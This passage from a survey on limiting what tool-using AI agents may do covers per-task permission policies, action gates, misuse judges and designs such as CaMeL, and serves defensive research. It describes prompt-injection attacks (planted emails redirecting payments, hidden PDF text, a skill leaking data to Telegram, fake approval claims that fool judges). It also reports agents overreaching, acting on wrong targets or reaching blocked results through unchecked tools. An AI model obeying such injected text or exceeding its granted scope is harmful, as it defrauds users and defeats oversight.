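The oldest way to set a scope is for an administrator or developer to write it. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), they must decide which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs a given tool, and which arguments the tool may receive, such as the amount and the payee. They must also limit how much of a tool's output the model gets back and what any sub-agent inherits. For the invoice job, these limits might keep the model from seeing the payroll messages in the same mailbox.

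An incoming email cannot alter a policy that a person wrote in advance, so an attacker can only look for harmful actions that the policy already allows. But the policy's author must anticipate the task, so companies usually write rules for roles instead, and a role covers far more than a single task. In a test described below, limiting permissions by department removed only 27.9% of the risk-weighted permissions that full access would have included.

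### Policies generated for each request

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, uses a language model to write a policy for each request. The model receives the request, the tool documentation, some example policies and any context the developer has marked as trusted. For each tool function, the policy specifies whether the agent may call it, what its arguments must look like, and why. Ordinary code then checks every proposed action against the policy. If it blocks an action, it returns the policy's reason so that the agent can try something else.

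For a request to answer urgent work emails, the model wrote a policy that allowed Alice's agent to send mail only from her address, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. The policy blocked all deletions. For the invoice job, a policy could restrict payments to accounts on the supplier list and amounts up to €1,000. It could not include the €640 the printer is owed, because that figure is in an email that a stranger may have written, and the model never sees such emails.

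This separation keeps an injected instruction from rewriting the policy, but it also limits what the policy can express. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their system can't predict the right actions for a request such as "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". They also note that the policy's quality depends on how accurately the model infers what the user wants. An attacker's best way to influence the policy is through context that the developer trusts by mistake. For example, the prototype trusted email addresses and file names, and an email address can be long enough to contain instructions.

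With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks, about as many as under the fixed policy that refused only deletions. The researchers also planted an email asking the reader to forward all messages about urgent security problems to an employee's address. The agent without a policy forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise mail, and the policy that refused only deletions didn't block the forwarding. Conseca blocked it in every task except the one in which the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. This result is encouraging, but it rests on one planted message and tasks that the researchers wrote themselves.

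*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Conseca's guarantee assumes the policy generator is safe, and that a compromised agent can search for harmful actions within the policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian list the generator among the parts they trust, so the first objection restates their assumption. The second is stronger, because an agent under an attacker's influence could still pay any supplier on the list €1,000 that the company doesn't owe.

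*MetaPermit* (2026) leaves less to the model's discretion. A model answers five fixed questions about a request and a proposed action, including whether the tool is necessary for the goal and whether its arguments fit that goal. People write rules beforehand that turn the answers into a decision. The company can inspect these rules once, but a wrong answer from the model still leads to a wrong decision.

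### Permissions predicted before work starts

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a classifier with 355 million parameters to read a task description and predict which of 15 permissions the task needs, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. The agent receives a permission only if the classifier predicts it and the department's fixed limit includes it. Further rules, drawn from company policy, remove risky combinations of permissions. Noyan used 500 labelled tasks from an invented company for training and 100 for testing.

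Noyan weighted each permission from one to three by risk and compared every arrangement with an agent that held all fifteen. Department limits alone removed 27.9% of the weighted total, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. The measure also counts the removal of permissions that the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. With both in place, 23% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed.

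Before the experiments, Noyan set a deployment standard that fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission and precision had to be at least 0.90. Precision here is the share of granted permissions that were needed, averaged over the permission types. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a far larger general-purpose model that Noyan prompted with six examples, left only 11% of tasks without a needed permission, but its precision was 0.842. The rules against combinations removed no further permissions while the classifier was working. With the classifier bypassed, they cut the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

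Permissions are granted before the agent starts work, so an injected email that it reads later can't expand them. But anyone who can influence the task description can, and Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too much if the description is poisoned. The bookkeeper could cause this unintentionally by pasting a supplier's message into her request.

These permissions are also too coarse to express the €1,000 limit. They can only give the invoice agent the payment tool or withhold it. Noyan attributes most of the remaining error to this coarseness. Permission to read a database, which covers both harmless and sensitive data, made up a quarter of the unneeded grants. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues aim for finer permissions, so that a request to send Bob $100 authorises only that transfer and not the transfer function in general. This is harder to do for the bookkeeper's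 request, because the amounts are in the invoices and not in her sentence.

### Dividing the authority among sources

In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) argue that no single input contains enough information to define a scope. The user's request gives the goal and the permitted destinations but not the procedure, while a document provides values but should not determine where they go. Their system, IntentCap, recognises four sources: the user's request, workflow instructions, the technical descriptions of tools, and what the agent finds while running. Each field of a proposed action has exactly one source that may fill it.

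In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result as an issue (an entry in a project's list of problems and tasks) in a software repository that the user names. A language model drafts a short-lived permission, which the paper calls a lease, to create one issue. Ordinary code then checks that the repository's name comes from the user's own words. If hidden text in a PDF names an attacker's repository, the check fails because the user's request doesn't contain that name. A lease can narrow what the user authorised but never widen it, and it expires on use. So even if an attacker completely controls the model that drafts leases, that model cannot approve anything.

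For invoices, such a rule could require every account number to come from the supplier list, provided the bookkeeper had named that list as the source of payees. The forged letter about the printer's new bank would then fail. But the amount has to come from the invoice unless the bookkeeper types in every figure herself, so a supplier who bills €900 for €600 of work would still get €900.

IntentCap accepted no unsafe action when tested on 3,746 replayed security-sensitive events from four existing test sets. In a separate test of usefulness, it covered all 3,813 legitimate actions. When the researchers merged the four sources that IntentCap keeps separate into one trusted pool, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused (94%), so the separation matters. But the replayed events came from attackers who had never seen this defence. The paper leaves complete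 attacks on a running agent, and attacks that adapt to IntentCap's source labelling, for future work. An adversary would target the labelling, because text that passes for the user's own words gains the user's authority.

### Can models write a policy that fits?

To generate a good policy, a model must be able to tell what a task needs. AuthBench, introduced in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, tests this with 120 command-line tasks. For each one, the model receives the instruction and the environment and writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, change or run. A good policy is sufficient, meaning the agent can finish the task, and tight, meaning it grants no access the task doesn't need.

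AuthBench found that leading models often omit files that the task requires and, in the same policy, grant access to sensitive files that it doesn't. Adjusting a threshold to make a model more cautious or more generous therefore wouldn't correct both mistakes. More reasoning time didn't solve the problem either, and made each model more consistent in its own kind of error.

Splitting the work into two steps gave better results than a single pass, which has to both find what is necessary and reject what is not. The model first simulates the task and lists everything it might need, then checks whether the task justifies each entry. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and it made attacks less successful for every model tested.

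Models show a similar weakness when they choose tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 models picked a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes another benchmark, FORTIS, which showed substantial over-privilege among ten frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

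### When the instruction is silent

If no policy settles a case, the agent can guess or ask. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a benchmark that tests which it does. They took 69 routine jobs in running software systems, such as deleting an old branch or restarting a service, and wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they name its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. Everything else stays the same, including the correct action. The agents ran without human confirmation.

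When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent. The agents often did nothing, so the share of all runs is lower, at 27.0% to 46.3%. The table gives results for the runs in which they acted, pooled over the five combinations of model and software.

| Instruction | Correct action and nothing more | Wrong target | Went too far |
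|---|---|---|---|
| Target named exactly | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target most ambiguous | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Action stated clearly | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Action stated most vaguely | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Little potential damage | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Great potential damage | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

An ambiguous target causes by far the most harm. In the run logs, agents picked a plausible object from their surroundings instead of asking which one the user meant. "Pay the caterer's bill" carries the same risk when the caterer has sent two bills. The potential damage hardly mattered, even to whether agents acted at all (65.5% of runs against 64.0%). Nearly a third of actions went too far even when the instruction named the target exactly, though most of the agents used small models and stronger ones may do better.

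The software an agent runs in affects how often it asks the user questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex software and 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit tool, though they didn't test this.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) examines when an agent should ask, using 156 short scenarios in which the agent can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Most scenarios come in pairs meant to differ in one feature, such as whether the user requested the action or whether anyone can undo it. When the instruction no longer covered the action, the rate at which models chose to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points across all ten models. The share of votes for acting among three student annotators fell less, from 80.6% to 52.8%.

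These results come from showing the models a proposed action and asking what they would do. When the same models had to carry out the task with tools, every one of them asked less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but asked the user a question in only 4.2% of its runs with tools. The two settings differ in several ways, and Pochampally doesn't claim to know which difference explains the drop. But a company that tests an agent by asking it about hypothetical actions will probably overestimate its caution.

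Models do far better with explicit rules. When a written policy determined the answer, three of the models decided correctly 97.3% to 100% of the time (averaging their accuracy on cases where they should act and cases where they should ask). The bookkeeper can't list everything, but a sentence stating that the €1,000 limit includes tax is probably worth writing.

Asking the user has drawbacks too. Ji and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. Those users may be clicking "yes" out of habit, or most of the requests may be reasonable. The form of the question also affects whether the agent acts on the answer. In Pochampally's test, the agent acted on a plain "yes" in 117 of 120 cases when it had asked a simple permission question, but in only a third of cases when it had asked about timing. An agent paying this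 month's invoices can ask once whether reminders for old bills count and apply the answer to every such reminder in the inbox. If it asks about each payment instead, the bookkeeper will learn to stop reading the requests. Asking still seems to help overall, since Zhang and colleagues found that agents that consulted the user first overreached less often.

### Can permissions follow the task at scale?

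These results are relevant to Kanchi's claim that permissions can't be tailored to each task at scale. Kanchi doesn't test the claim, and exempts agents that run in a tight sandbox for each task.

The claim is sound as a point about human labour, but the newer systems no longer need a person to write each policy. Conseca generates one in seconds. Noyan argues that agents are the first workers for whom control by task is enforceable, because their tasks arrive as machine-readable text. A small classifier can process that text on a company's own computers, and took about fourteen minutes to train on one graphics processor.

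Accuracy is the harder problem. If a company ran 1,000 tasks a day with Noyan's system and the error rate stayed at 23%, about 230 would fail or need a person to grant extra permission. None of these systems has yet reported results from a working company. Conseca's results came from 20 invented tasks, Noyan's from 100 test descriptions, and IntentCap's from replayed events. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

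Kanchi's claim therefore holds if it means that nobody can make permissions match the scope exactly for every task. But companies don't have to leave agents with everything their role allows, since even an imperfect classifier removed most of that excess. The balance is best for recurring work, because a new kind of request gets an untested policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest storing policies for common situations, and the invoice run happens every month. If the stored policy wrongly blocks the cleaning firm, the bookkeeper can correct it for later runs.

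## Enforcing the scope: least privilege and checks before each action

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, 1975) contains two rules behind most attempts to keep an agent within its scope. Least privilege means that every program runs with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Complete mediation means that the system checks every use of a privilege. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts least privilege to agents by applying it to each request separately.

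Designers apply both rules with a gate, a check outside the model that allows or blocks each proposed action before it takes effect. Common agent software doesn't include one by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two kits for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools the model can call, but by default none of them checks each call's actual amount and recipient before carrying it out.

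### The path of one payment

Suppose the agent has read the printer's €640 invoice and requests a payment, giving the amount and the account number. The gate checks the request before anything reaches the bank. Adding a gate can be simple. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes one for Pi, an open-source kit for coding agents, in which a function receives every tool call before the call runs and can cancel it.

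For the invoice job, the gate could check that the task includes the payment tool, that the amount is at most €1,000, and that the account number is on the supplier list. It should read the list directly rather than rely on the agent's report of it. If the request passes, the gate records its decision and forwards the payment to the bank, and the bank's confirmation goes back to the model as the result of the call.

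If hidden text in another email caused the model to send the same €640 to a stranger, the tool and the amount would be unchanged, so a gate that checked only those would let the payment through. *ToolFence* (2026) uses almost the same case. A user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, an injected message calls for an otherwise identical transfer to a different account, and the gate blocks it because the recipient doesn't match.

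The model shouldn't hold the banking password, because the agent could then bypass the gate and reach the bank directly. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a temporary token instead. The gate replaces the token with the user's real credentials only after a call passes its check. If the gate gave those credentials to the model, a hijacked agent could submit a harmless plan, collect the credentials and use them for something else.

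A gate also enforces limits that get lost when one agent hands work to another. Even if an executor never received the €1,000 limit, the gate still checks its actions against that limit. In *Authority Is Not a String*, the planner requests permissions for each sub-agent it creates, and ordinary software keeps those permissions below a ceiling set for the whole task.

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, build a harness around the separation between proposing an action and carrying it out. It is meant to let a company see and control what the agent is doing and, after a failure, establish which call was responsible. They don't claim that it formally guarantees safety.

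### What four systems restrict

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a small formal language for the gate's rules. Each rule names a tool, states conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids the calls that match. Forbidding rules take precedence, and the gate blocks any call that matches no rule. For the invoice job, a single rule could allow payments of at most 1,000 to accounts on the supplier list.

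A language model drafts these rules from the user's request and can revise them during the run. This lets Progent handle a request that Conseca can't, such as "do what Alice's email asks". At first, the rules allow the agent only to fetch that email. If Alice asks for a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, the agent needs more tools, but an attacker could ask for more tools by email too. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warned in March 2026 that malicious text in a tool's output might lead the update mechanism to loosen the policy.

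Progent's current version uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare the old policy with the proposed one. The new policy takes effect at once if it allows nothing that the old one blocked, but needs approval if it allows any additional call. An attacker who fools the model can still get permissions removed, which may stop the job, but can't add any without approval.

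Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data. With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, and the agent did its legitimate tasks about as well. On another test set, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

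In these tests, the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the low attack rates don't depend on anyone's vigilance. Most of the protection came from the initial policy, which by itself reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When people reviewed that policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Reviewing took little work because only 6% of updates were expansions. Progent also helped Claude Sonnet 4, which was already hard to hijack, by reducing the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

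MiniScope restricts which groups of functions an agent can call, but not the arguments it passes to them. Services such as Gmail already sort their functions into permission groups for OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an outside program access without revealing a password. Zhu and colleagues work out which groups contain which others, assign more weight to groups that unlock more functions, and then calculate the combination with the lowest total weight that covers the agent's plan. The calculation is necessary because the groups overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 functions are available through more than one group. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the lowest-weight combination is unique.

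The user decides whether to grant each new group of permissions once, for the session or permanently. In one example, an email tells the agent to delete the message after replying. The agent has permission only to read mail, so the user sees a request for full access to the mailbox and can notice that something is wrong. The check added 1% to 6% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of requests needed the user's confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

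The calculation also revealed excess permissions in real products. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 functions when 32 were enough. The extra access allowed it to change and delete mail, although the product advertised only reading. But even with the smallest group, MiniScope can't enforce the €1,000 limit, because it doesn't check the amount or the payee once the user has granted payments.

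*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) reverses Progent's default by allowing any action that no rule restricts. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, one rule runs before any bank transfer and asks the user to confirm if the recipient is outside the user's family. A response can also stop the run, carry out a fixed action or make the model reconsider. Triggers can be events in the environment, so a rule for a self-driving car can increase its following distance when another vehicle comes within ten metres.

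Wang and colleagues wrote rules against ten kinds of household hazard, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without the rules, a robot agent completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With them, it completed none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In a test with risky programming requests, the rules flagged 333 programs, but the researchers inspected them and let 58 run because they judged them harmless.

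The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so these results show that AgentSpec can express suitable rules, but not that a company would think of the right ones in advance. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87% of risky programs and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios, while the handwritten rules prevented violations in all eight.

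SkillScope works earlier than a gate would, by examining skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people download to extend an agent. One real skill, deep-work, records and charts a user's periods of concentrated work. It also directs the agent to send the report, the computer's network settings and its command history to an outside account on the messaging service Telegram.

To find such actions, Wu and colleagues map what a skill can do, generate requests that would use it, and replay each request with a suspicious action removed. They count the action as excessive if the request didn't authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. SkillScope then rewrites the skill so that the action runs only when a task requires it. In their tests, this reduced excessive actions by 88.56%, and all the legitimate tasks still worked.

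SkillScope confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 published skills, or nearly one in ten. On 200 hand-labelled skills, it achieved an F1 score of 94.53%, a measure that combines precision with the share of bad skills found. It can't catch a skill if the harmful behaviour doesn't appear in the skill's files or during the replay.

The four systems would treat the invoice job quite differently:

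| System | What it restricts | What happens to an action no rule covers | The €1,400 payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Each call, by tool and arguments | The gate blocks it | Blocked if the policy includes the limit |
| MiniScope | Groups of functions | The user decides | Allowed once the user has granted payments |
| AgentSpec | Situations that a rule describes | It goes ahead | Stopped only if somebody wrote a rule for it |
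| SkillScope | Actions built into a downloaded skill | The skill keeps it | Unaffected unless a skill causes it |

### Rules that a gate can enforce exactly

Even a gate that never misjudges a fact can't enforce every rule. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out which rules it can enforce. In the paper, enforcing a rule means stopping every run from breaking it and never interfering with a run that keeps it. A gate that blocked everything would meet only the first requirement.

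Ray proves that a gate can meet the whole standard for a rule exactly when two conditions hold. First, every violation must appear at a definite step and be impossible to put right later. Second, the gate must be able to recognise that step from the proposed action and what it has stored about earlier actions. The gate can then enforce the rule simply by following the run and refusing any step that would break it.

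A cap of €1,000 per payee per day meets both conditions. The gate stores a running total for each payee and date. If the agent proposes paying the printer €600 and then €300, the gate allows both payments, which bring the day's total to €900. It then blocks a payment of €200, because the total would reach €1,100. The blocked payment isn't added to the total, so the agent could still pay the printer another €100 that day.

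A rule about single payments would have allowed all three, since each is well below €1,000. Progent's rules set conditions only on the current call, so a fixed set of them can't express this cap. The gate must also keep a record of earlier payments and use a clock that the agent can't influence. If it took the date from the payment request, the agent could get a new allowance by writing tomorrow's date. Even with a reliable clock, the cap wouldn't stop the builder from collecting €900 on each of three days.

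By contrast, no gate can enforce the rule that every payment is eventually confirmed, for example by a receipt from the supplier. The gate has to allow or block each payment before any receipt exists. If it allows the payment and no receipt ever comes, the company has broken the rule and can't take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it may have stopped one that the supplier would have confirmed the next morning. Waiting doesn't help, because the supplier sends a receipt only after the payment.

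The rule fails Ray's first condition. However long the company has waited, the receipt could still arrive, so no definite step shows a violation. A seven-day deadline would create such a step, but a gate couldn't enforce it, because a gate can only block actions and can't stop time from passing. The company can instead use a weaker rule that forbids paying a supplier again until the supplier has confirmed the previous payment. A gate can enforce this rule, which limits the company to one unconfirmed payment per supplier.

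Being able to enforce a policy at a gate doesn't mean being able to predict what the policy will do. A company might want a program to check in advance whether its rules could ever block anything, since a rule that never applies is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can do this for every policy if the policy language has two counters that can go up and down and that rules can test for zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so someone could write a policy that blocks an action only if a given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can predict whether a program will stop.

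A checker can answer the question if the policy language is more restricted. Counters may only go up, rules may compare them only with fixed numbers, and each payee's total must be independent of every other payee's. The checker then doesn't have to consider endless totals, because a total's exact value no longer matters once it passes €1,000. It also needs to consider only one payee to find out whether the cap can ever block a payment. The check can still take a long time for a complicated policy.

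This language covers spending caps, quotas and rules such as "send nothing after the user withdraws permission". It excludes a policy that subtracts refunds from the day's total, because counters in the language can't go down. A gate could still enforce that policy, but the company would lose the guarantee that a program can check the policy beforehand.

### Rules that need judgement

Some rules depend on facts that ordinary code can't determine, such as whether an email contains personal data. Someone's name might appear in a public press release or next to a medical diagnosis. For these rules, the gate usually sends the action to a language model or another classifier, which scores it. The gate blocks the action if the score passes a threshold.

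This judge can miss a violation or falsely block a proper action. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, ten of which are violations. With a miss rate of 5%, the gate stops 9.5 violations on average and allows 0.5. With a false-block rate of 2%, it also stops about 200 of the 9,990 proper actions, so only about one block in 22 is correct. Someone who reviewed every block would spend most of the time releasing legitimate emails.

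Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false blocks. Each miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate for a given set of information, and Ray notes that no combination of judges using the same information can beat it. Better information can improve the trade-off if the judge can use it. One of his tests kept the action and instruction the same and changed only the instruction's source, from the trusted user to untrusted data. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the untrusted version the higher risk score in about 97% of pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in 56%, and one with half a billion did no better than chance.

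Ray also had 23 judges score 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attack instructions from AgentDojo. Depending on the judge, a randomly chosen attack scored above a randomly chosen user task 66% to 86% of the time. Both sets lacked the context of a working agent, so the figures don't indicate how well the judges would perform in use.

A company can calibrate the threshold by collecting known violations and choosing a value that catches enough of them. The method Ray used keeps the expected miss rate below a chosen target, provided that future violations resemble those in the sample. With a target of 10%, the model Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of proper requests. With a target of 5%, every judge blocked everything, because the method needs at least 19 known violations to guarantee that target and half of Ray's sample contained only 17 or 18.

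Commercial agents already use such judges. *CAGE* (2026) describes Claude Code's auto mode, which allows reading automatically but has a classifier check shell commands and actions that affect the outside world. The paper also cites a stress test in which the system often missed violations when server-administration tasks were ambiguous.

### Attackers and second attempts

Calibrating a judge on ordinary violations doesn't protect against an attacker, because the attacker can change what the judge reads without changing what the action does. For example, an email that leaks customer records still leaks them if its text claims that an administrator approved it. When Ray added a short claim of this kind to the 35 attack instructions and kept the threshold fixed, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges he tested.

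Increases of that size make a safety guarantee useless. Suppose a company wants at most 5% of runs to contain a missed violation, and a run may include ten attempts. One simple way is to limit misses to 0.5% per attempt. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by 20 percentage points, Ray's upper limit on the share of unsafe runs becomes 5% plus ten times 20%, which is more than 100% and so guarantees nothing.

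The company could restore the guarantee by calibrating to a stricter target, but only if it first proved that no attack could raise the miss rate by 0.5 points or more. Testing known attacks can't prove this, because a better attack may exist. In the worst case, the attacker makes violations look exactly like proper actions, and the gate can catch every violation only by blocking every action.

Blocking a call also affects what the agent does next, because it usually produces an error message that the agent reads before trying to continue. Progent's default message encourages this: "Please try other tools or arguments and continue to finish the user task". After the gate blocks the €1,400 payment, the agent might put the invoice on the bookkeeper's list, as it should, or it might try two payments of €700.

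Recordings of an agent running without a gate can't show how it will respond to being blocked. Ray imagines two systems that behave identically until a gate blocks their first action. One then stops, while the other proposes a new violation. Their records without a gate would look the same, but the second system needs more blocking to keep it safe. A company therefore has to test the agent and the gate together.

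Ray did this with a small agent in 949 AgentDojo runs under each condition. The gates used language models of two sizes as judges.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |

The smaller judge made the agent much safer, mainly by blocking most of the actions the agent attempted. The larger judge interfered far less, but its effect on attacks wasn't statistically significant across the test's task groups. These results don't support using either judge as a gate in a working company, though both were small models by current standards.

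In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, some attacks succeeded only when a gate was present. With the smaller judge, this happened in five tasks, while in 34 the attack succeeded only without the gate. With the larger judge, the counts were 22 and 29. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with the gate to the agent's reaction to being blocked. Chance may explain some of them, since a language model can behave differently when the same task runs twice.

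Designers can also have Progent end the run or ask the user to decide after it blocks an action. For payments, either may be safer than letting the agent try again. A more basic precaution is to gate every route to the same result. In the stress test of Claude Code, an agent could sometimes make a change through a tool that the classifier didn't examine. Similarly, if the company gates the payment tool but also gives the agent a browser logged in to the bank, the agent can pay the €1,400 there.

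## Keeping untrusted data from steering the plan

A gate checks an action after the model has chosen it. Designers can also arrange the work so that text from strangers doesn't influence the choice. They again split the job into parts, this time for security rather than to reduce mistakes. The part that reads the invoices must not decide what to do.

### Why an invoice can change the plan

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stretch of text, as David C warned. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that every message in an agent's conversation has a tag for its source, but the software joins all the messages into a single string before the model reads them.

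If the printer's invoice contains a line telling the agent to pay every open invoice to a new account, nothing in the string forces the model to treat that line differently from the bookkeeper's request. The line also stays in the conversation, so it can affect later payments to other suppliers. (An honest reminder about late fees can push an agent off its task too, but its author isn't trying to take control.)

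Developers train models to prioritize the user's instructions over text from tools, and this helps. But Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it doesn't solve prompt injection, because nobody knows how to reliably make a model follow instructions in one kind of text while treating another kind only as data.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, assume that untrusted text can fool the model. They require that once an agent has read such text, the text cannot trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. The agent's output must also be safe, so it shouldn't contain text that manipulates another agent later or a link that leaks data. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current language models,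 and ask which narrower agents can.

### Six patterns

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" describes six designs, the simplest of which is the action selector. The model translates a request into one of several predefined actions and never sees what the action returns. A shop's chatbot, for example, might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or open the password settings. Text in the returned data can't influence the model, but developers have to program every action beforehand.

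In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. If asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss, it plans to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says.

The map-reduce pattern, named after a distributed computing method, uses a separate model call to read each document and return an answer in a strict format, such as yes or no. Ordinary code, or a model that receives only those answers, then combines them. In one of the paper's examples, an agent looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could have achieved the same thing by sending a real invoice.

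Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers in named variables. The privileged model can then order a payment of AMOUNT to ACCOUNT without seeing either value, and the software fills in the values when the payment runs.

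Code-then-execute goes further and has the privileged model write a complete program, with loops and branches, before any data arrives.

Context minimisation deals with a different risk, malicious text in the request itself. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add instructions to offer a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database query and deletes the customer's words before the model writes its reply. The same method would help if the bookkeeper pasted a supplier's message into her request.

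Applied to the invoice job, each pattern gives up something different:

| Pattern | What is fixed beforehand | What untrusted text can still affect | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The ready-made actions and the choice among them | Values that ordinary code handles inside an action | Use the model to interpret a message |
| Plan then execute | Which tools run, and in what order | The contents of each call, such as an account number | Add a step because of something it found |
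| Map-reduce | The question about each message and the form of the answer | The answer about that one message | Weigh the full text of several messages together |
| Dual model | The planner's view, limited to the request and variable names | The contents of the variables | Revise the plan in response to a message's wording |
| Code then execute | The whole program, branches included | Values, and which branch runs | Handle a case that the program doesn't provide for |
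| Context minimisation | The action chosen from the request | That first choice, but no later step | Respond to details that the first step left out |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten imagined applications, mostly starting with an unprotected design and moving to safer ones. In seven of them, even the last design remains open to some manipulation. Malicious files can still end up in the wrong folder, a job applicant can inflate their CV's ranking, and a reviewer can claim that a product has every good quality on the list. An attacker can alter text in an email assistant's draft reply or fool the filters protecting a database agent. Someone asking about a medicine can get a chatbot to skip the warnings. The seventh application is a coding agent, where the paper describes a surviving injection as unlikely but not impossible.

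The paper lists no weakness in the last design for the other three applications, which are customer service, medical diagnosis and booking. The booking assistant probably has one, because it uses an isolated model to rate hotels, and a hotel's description could inflate its own rating just as a CV can. Most of these remaining attacks involve false or misleading content, which separating the planner from the reader cannot correct.

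### CaMeL, step by step

The best-known code-then-execute system is CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025.

CaMeL's planner reads the bookkeeper's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted version of the Python language. For the invoice job, the core of the program might look like this, leaving out the step that discards other mail:

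```
for message in read_mail("this month"):
    invoice = ask_reader("Give supplier, amount, account", message)
    if invoice.amount <= 1000:
        pay(invoice.amount, invoice.account)
    else:
        add_to_report(invoice)
```

The planner has finished before the program opens the first email, so no email can add a line to it.

The program's second line passes one message to the isolated reader, a model without tools that returns values in a set format, here a name and two numbers. If the message contains an instruction to pay everything to a new account, it may well mislead the reader, but the reader can only return the wrong values. It can't call the payment tool, and the planner never sees the message.

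A special interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source. The account number gets a label showing that it came from an email, and any value the program computes from it inherits that label. Labels can also record who may see a value.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the arguments against a policy. In Willison's example, the policy always allows reading mail but allows sending it only to trusted addresses, and the interpreter asks the user about any other address. A payment policy could accept an account number from an email only if the number is on the supplier list. If the bookkeeper had typed the account number into her request, its label would show that, and the policy could accept it without checking the list.

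CaMeL adds the labels and the policy check to the dual-model pattern. Dividing the work between two models also helps protect privacy. Extracting an amount is easier than planning, so a small model on the company's own computer can act as the reader, and the planner's supplier then never sees the invoices.

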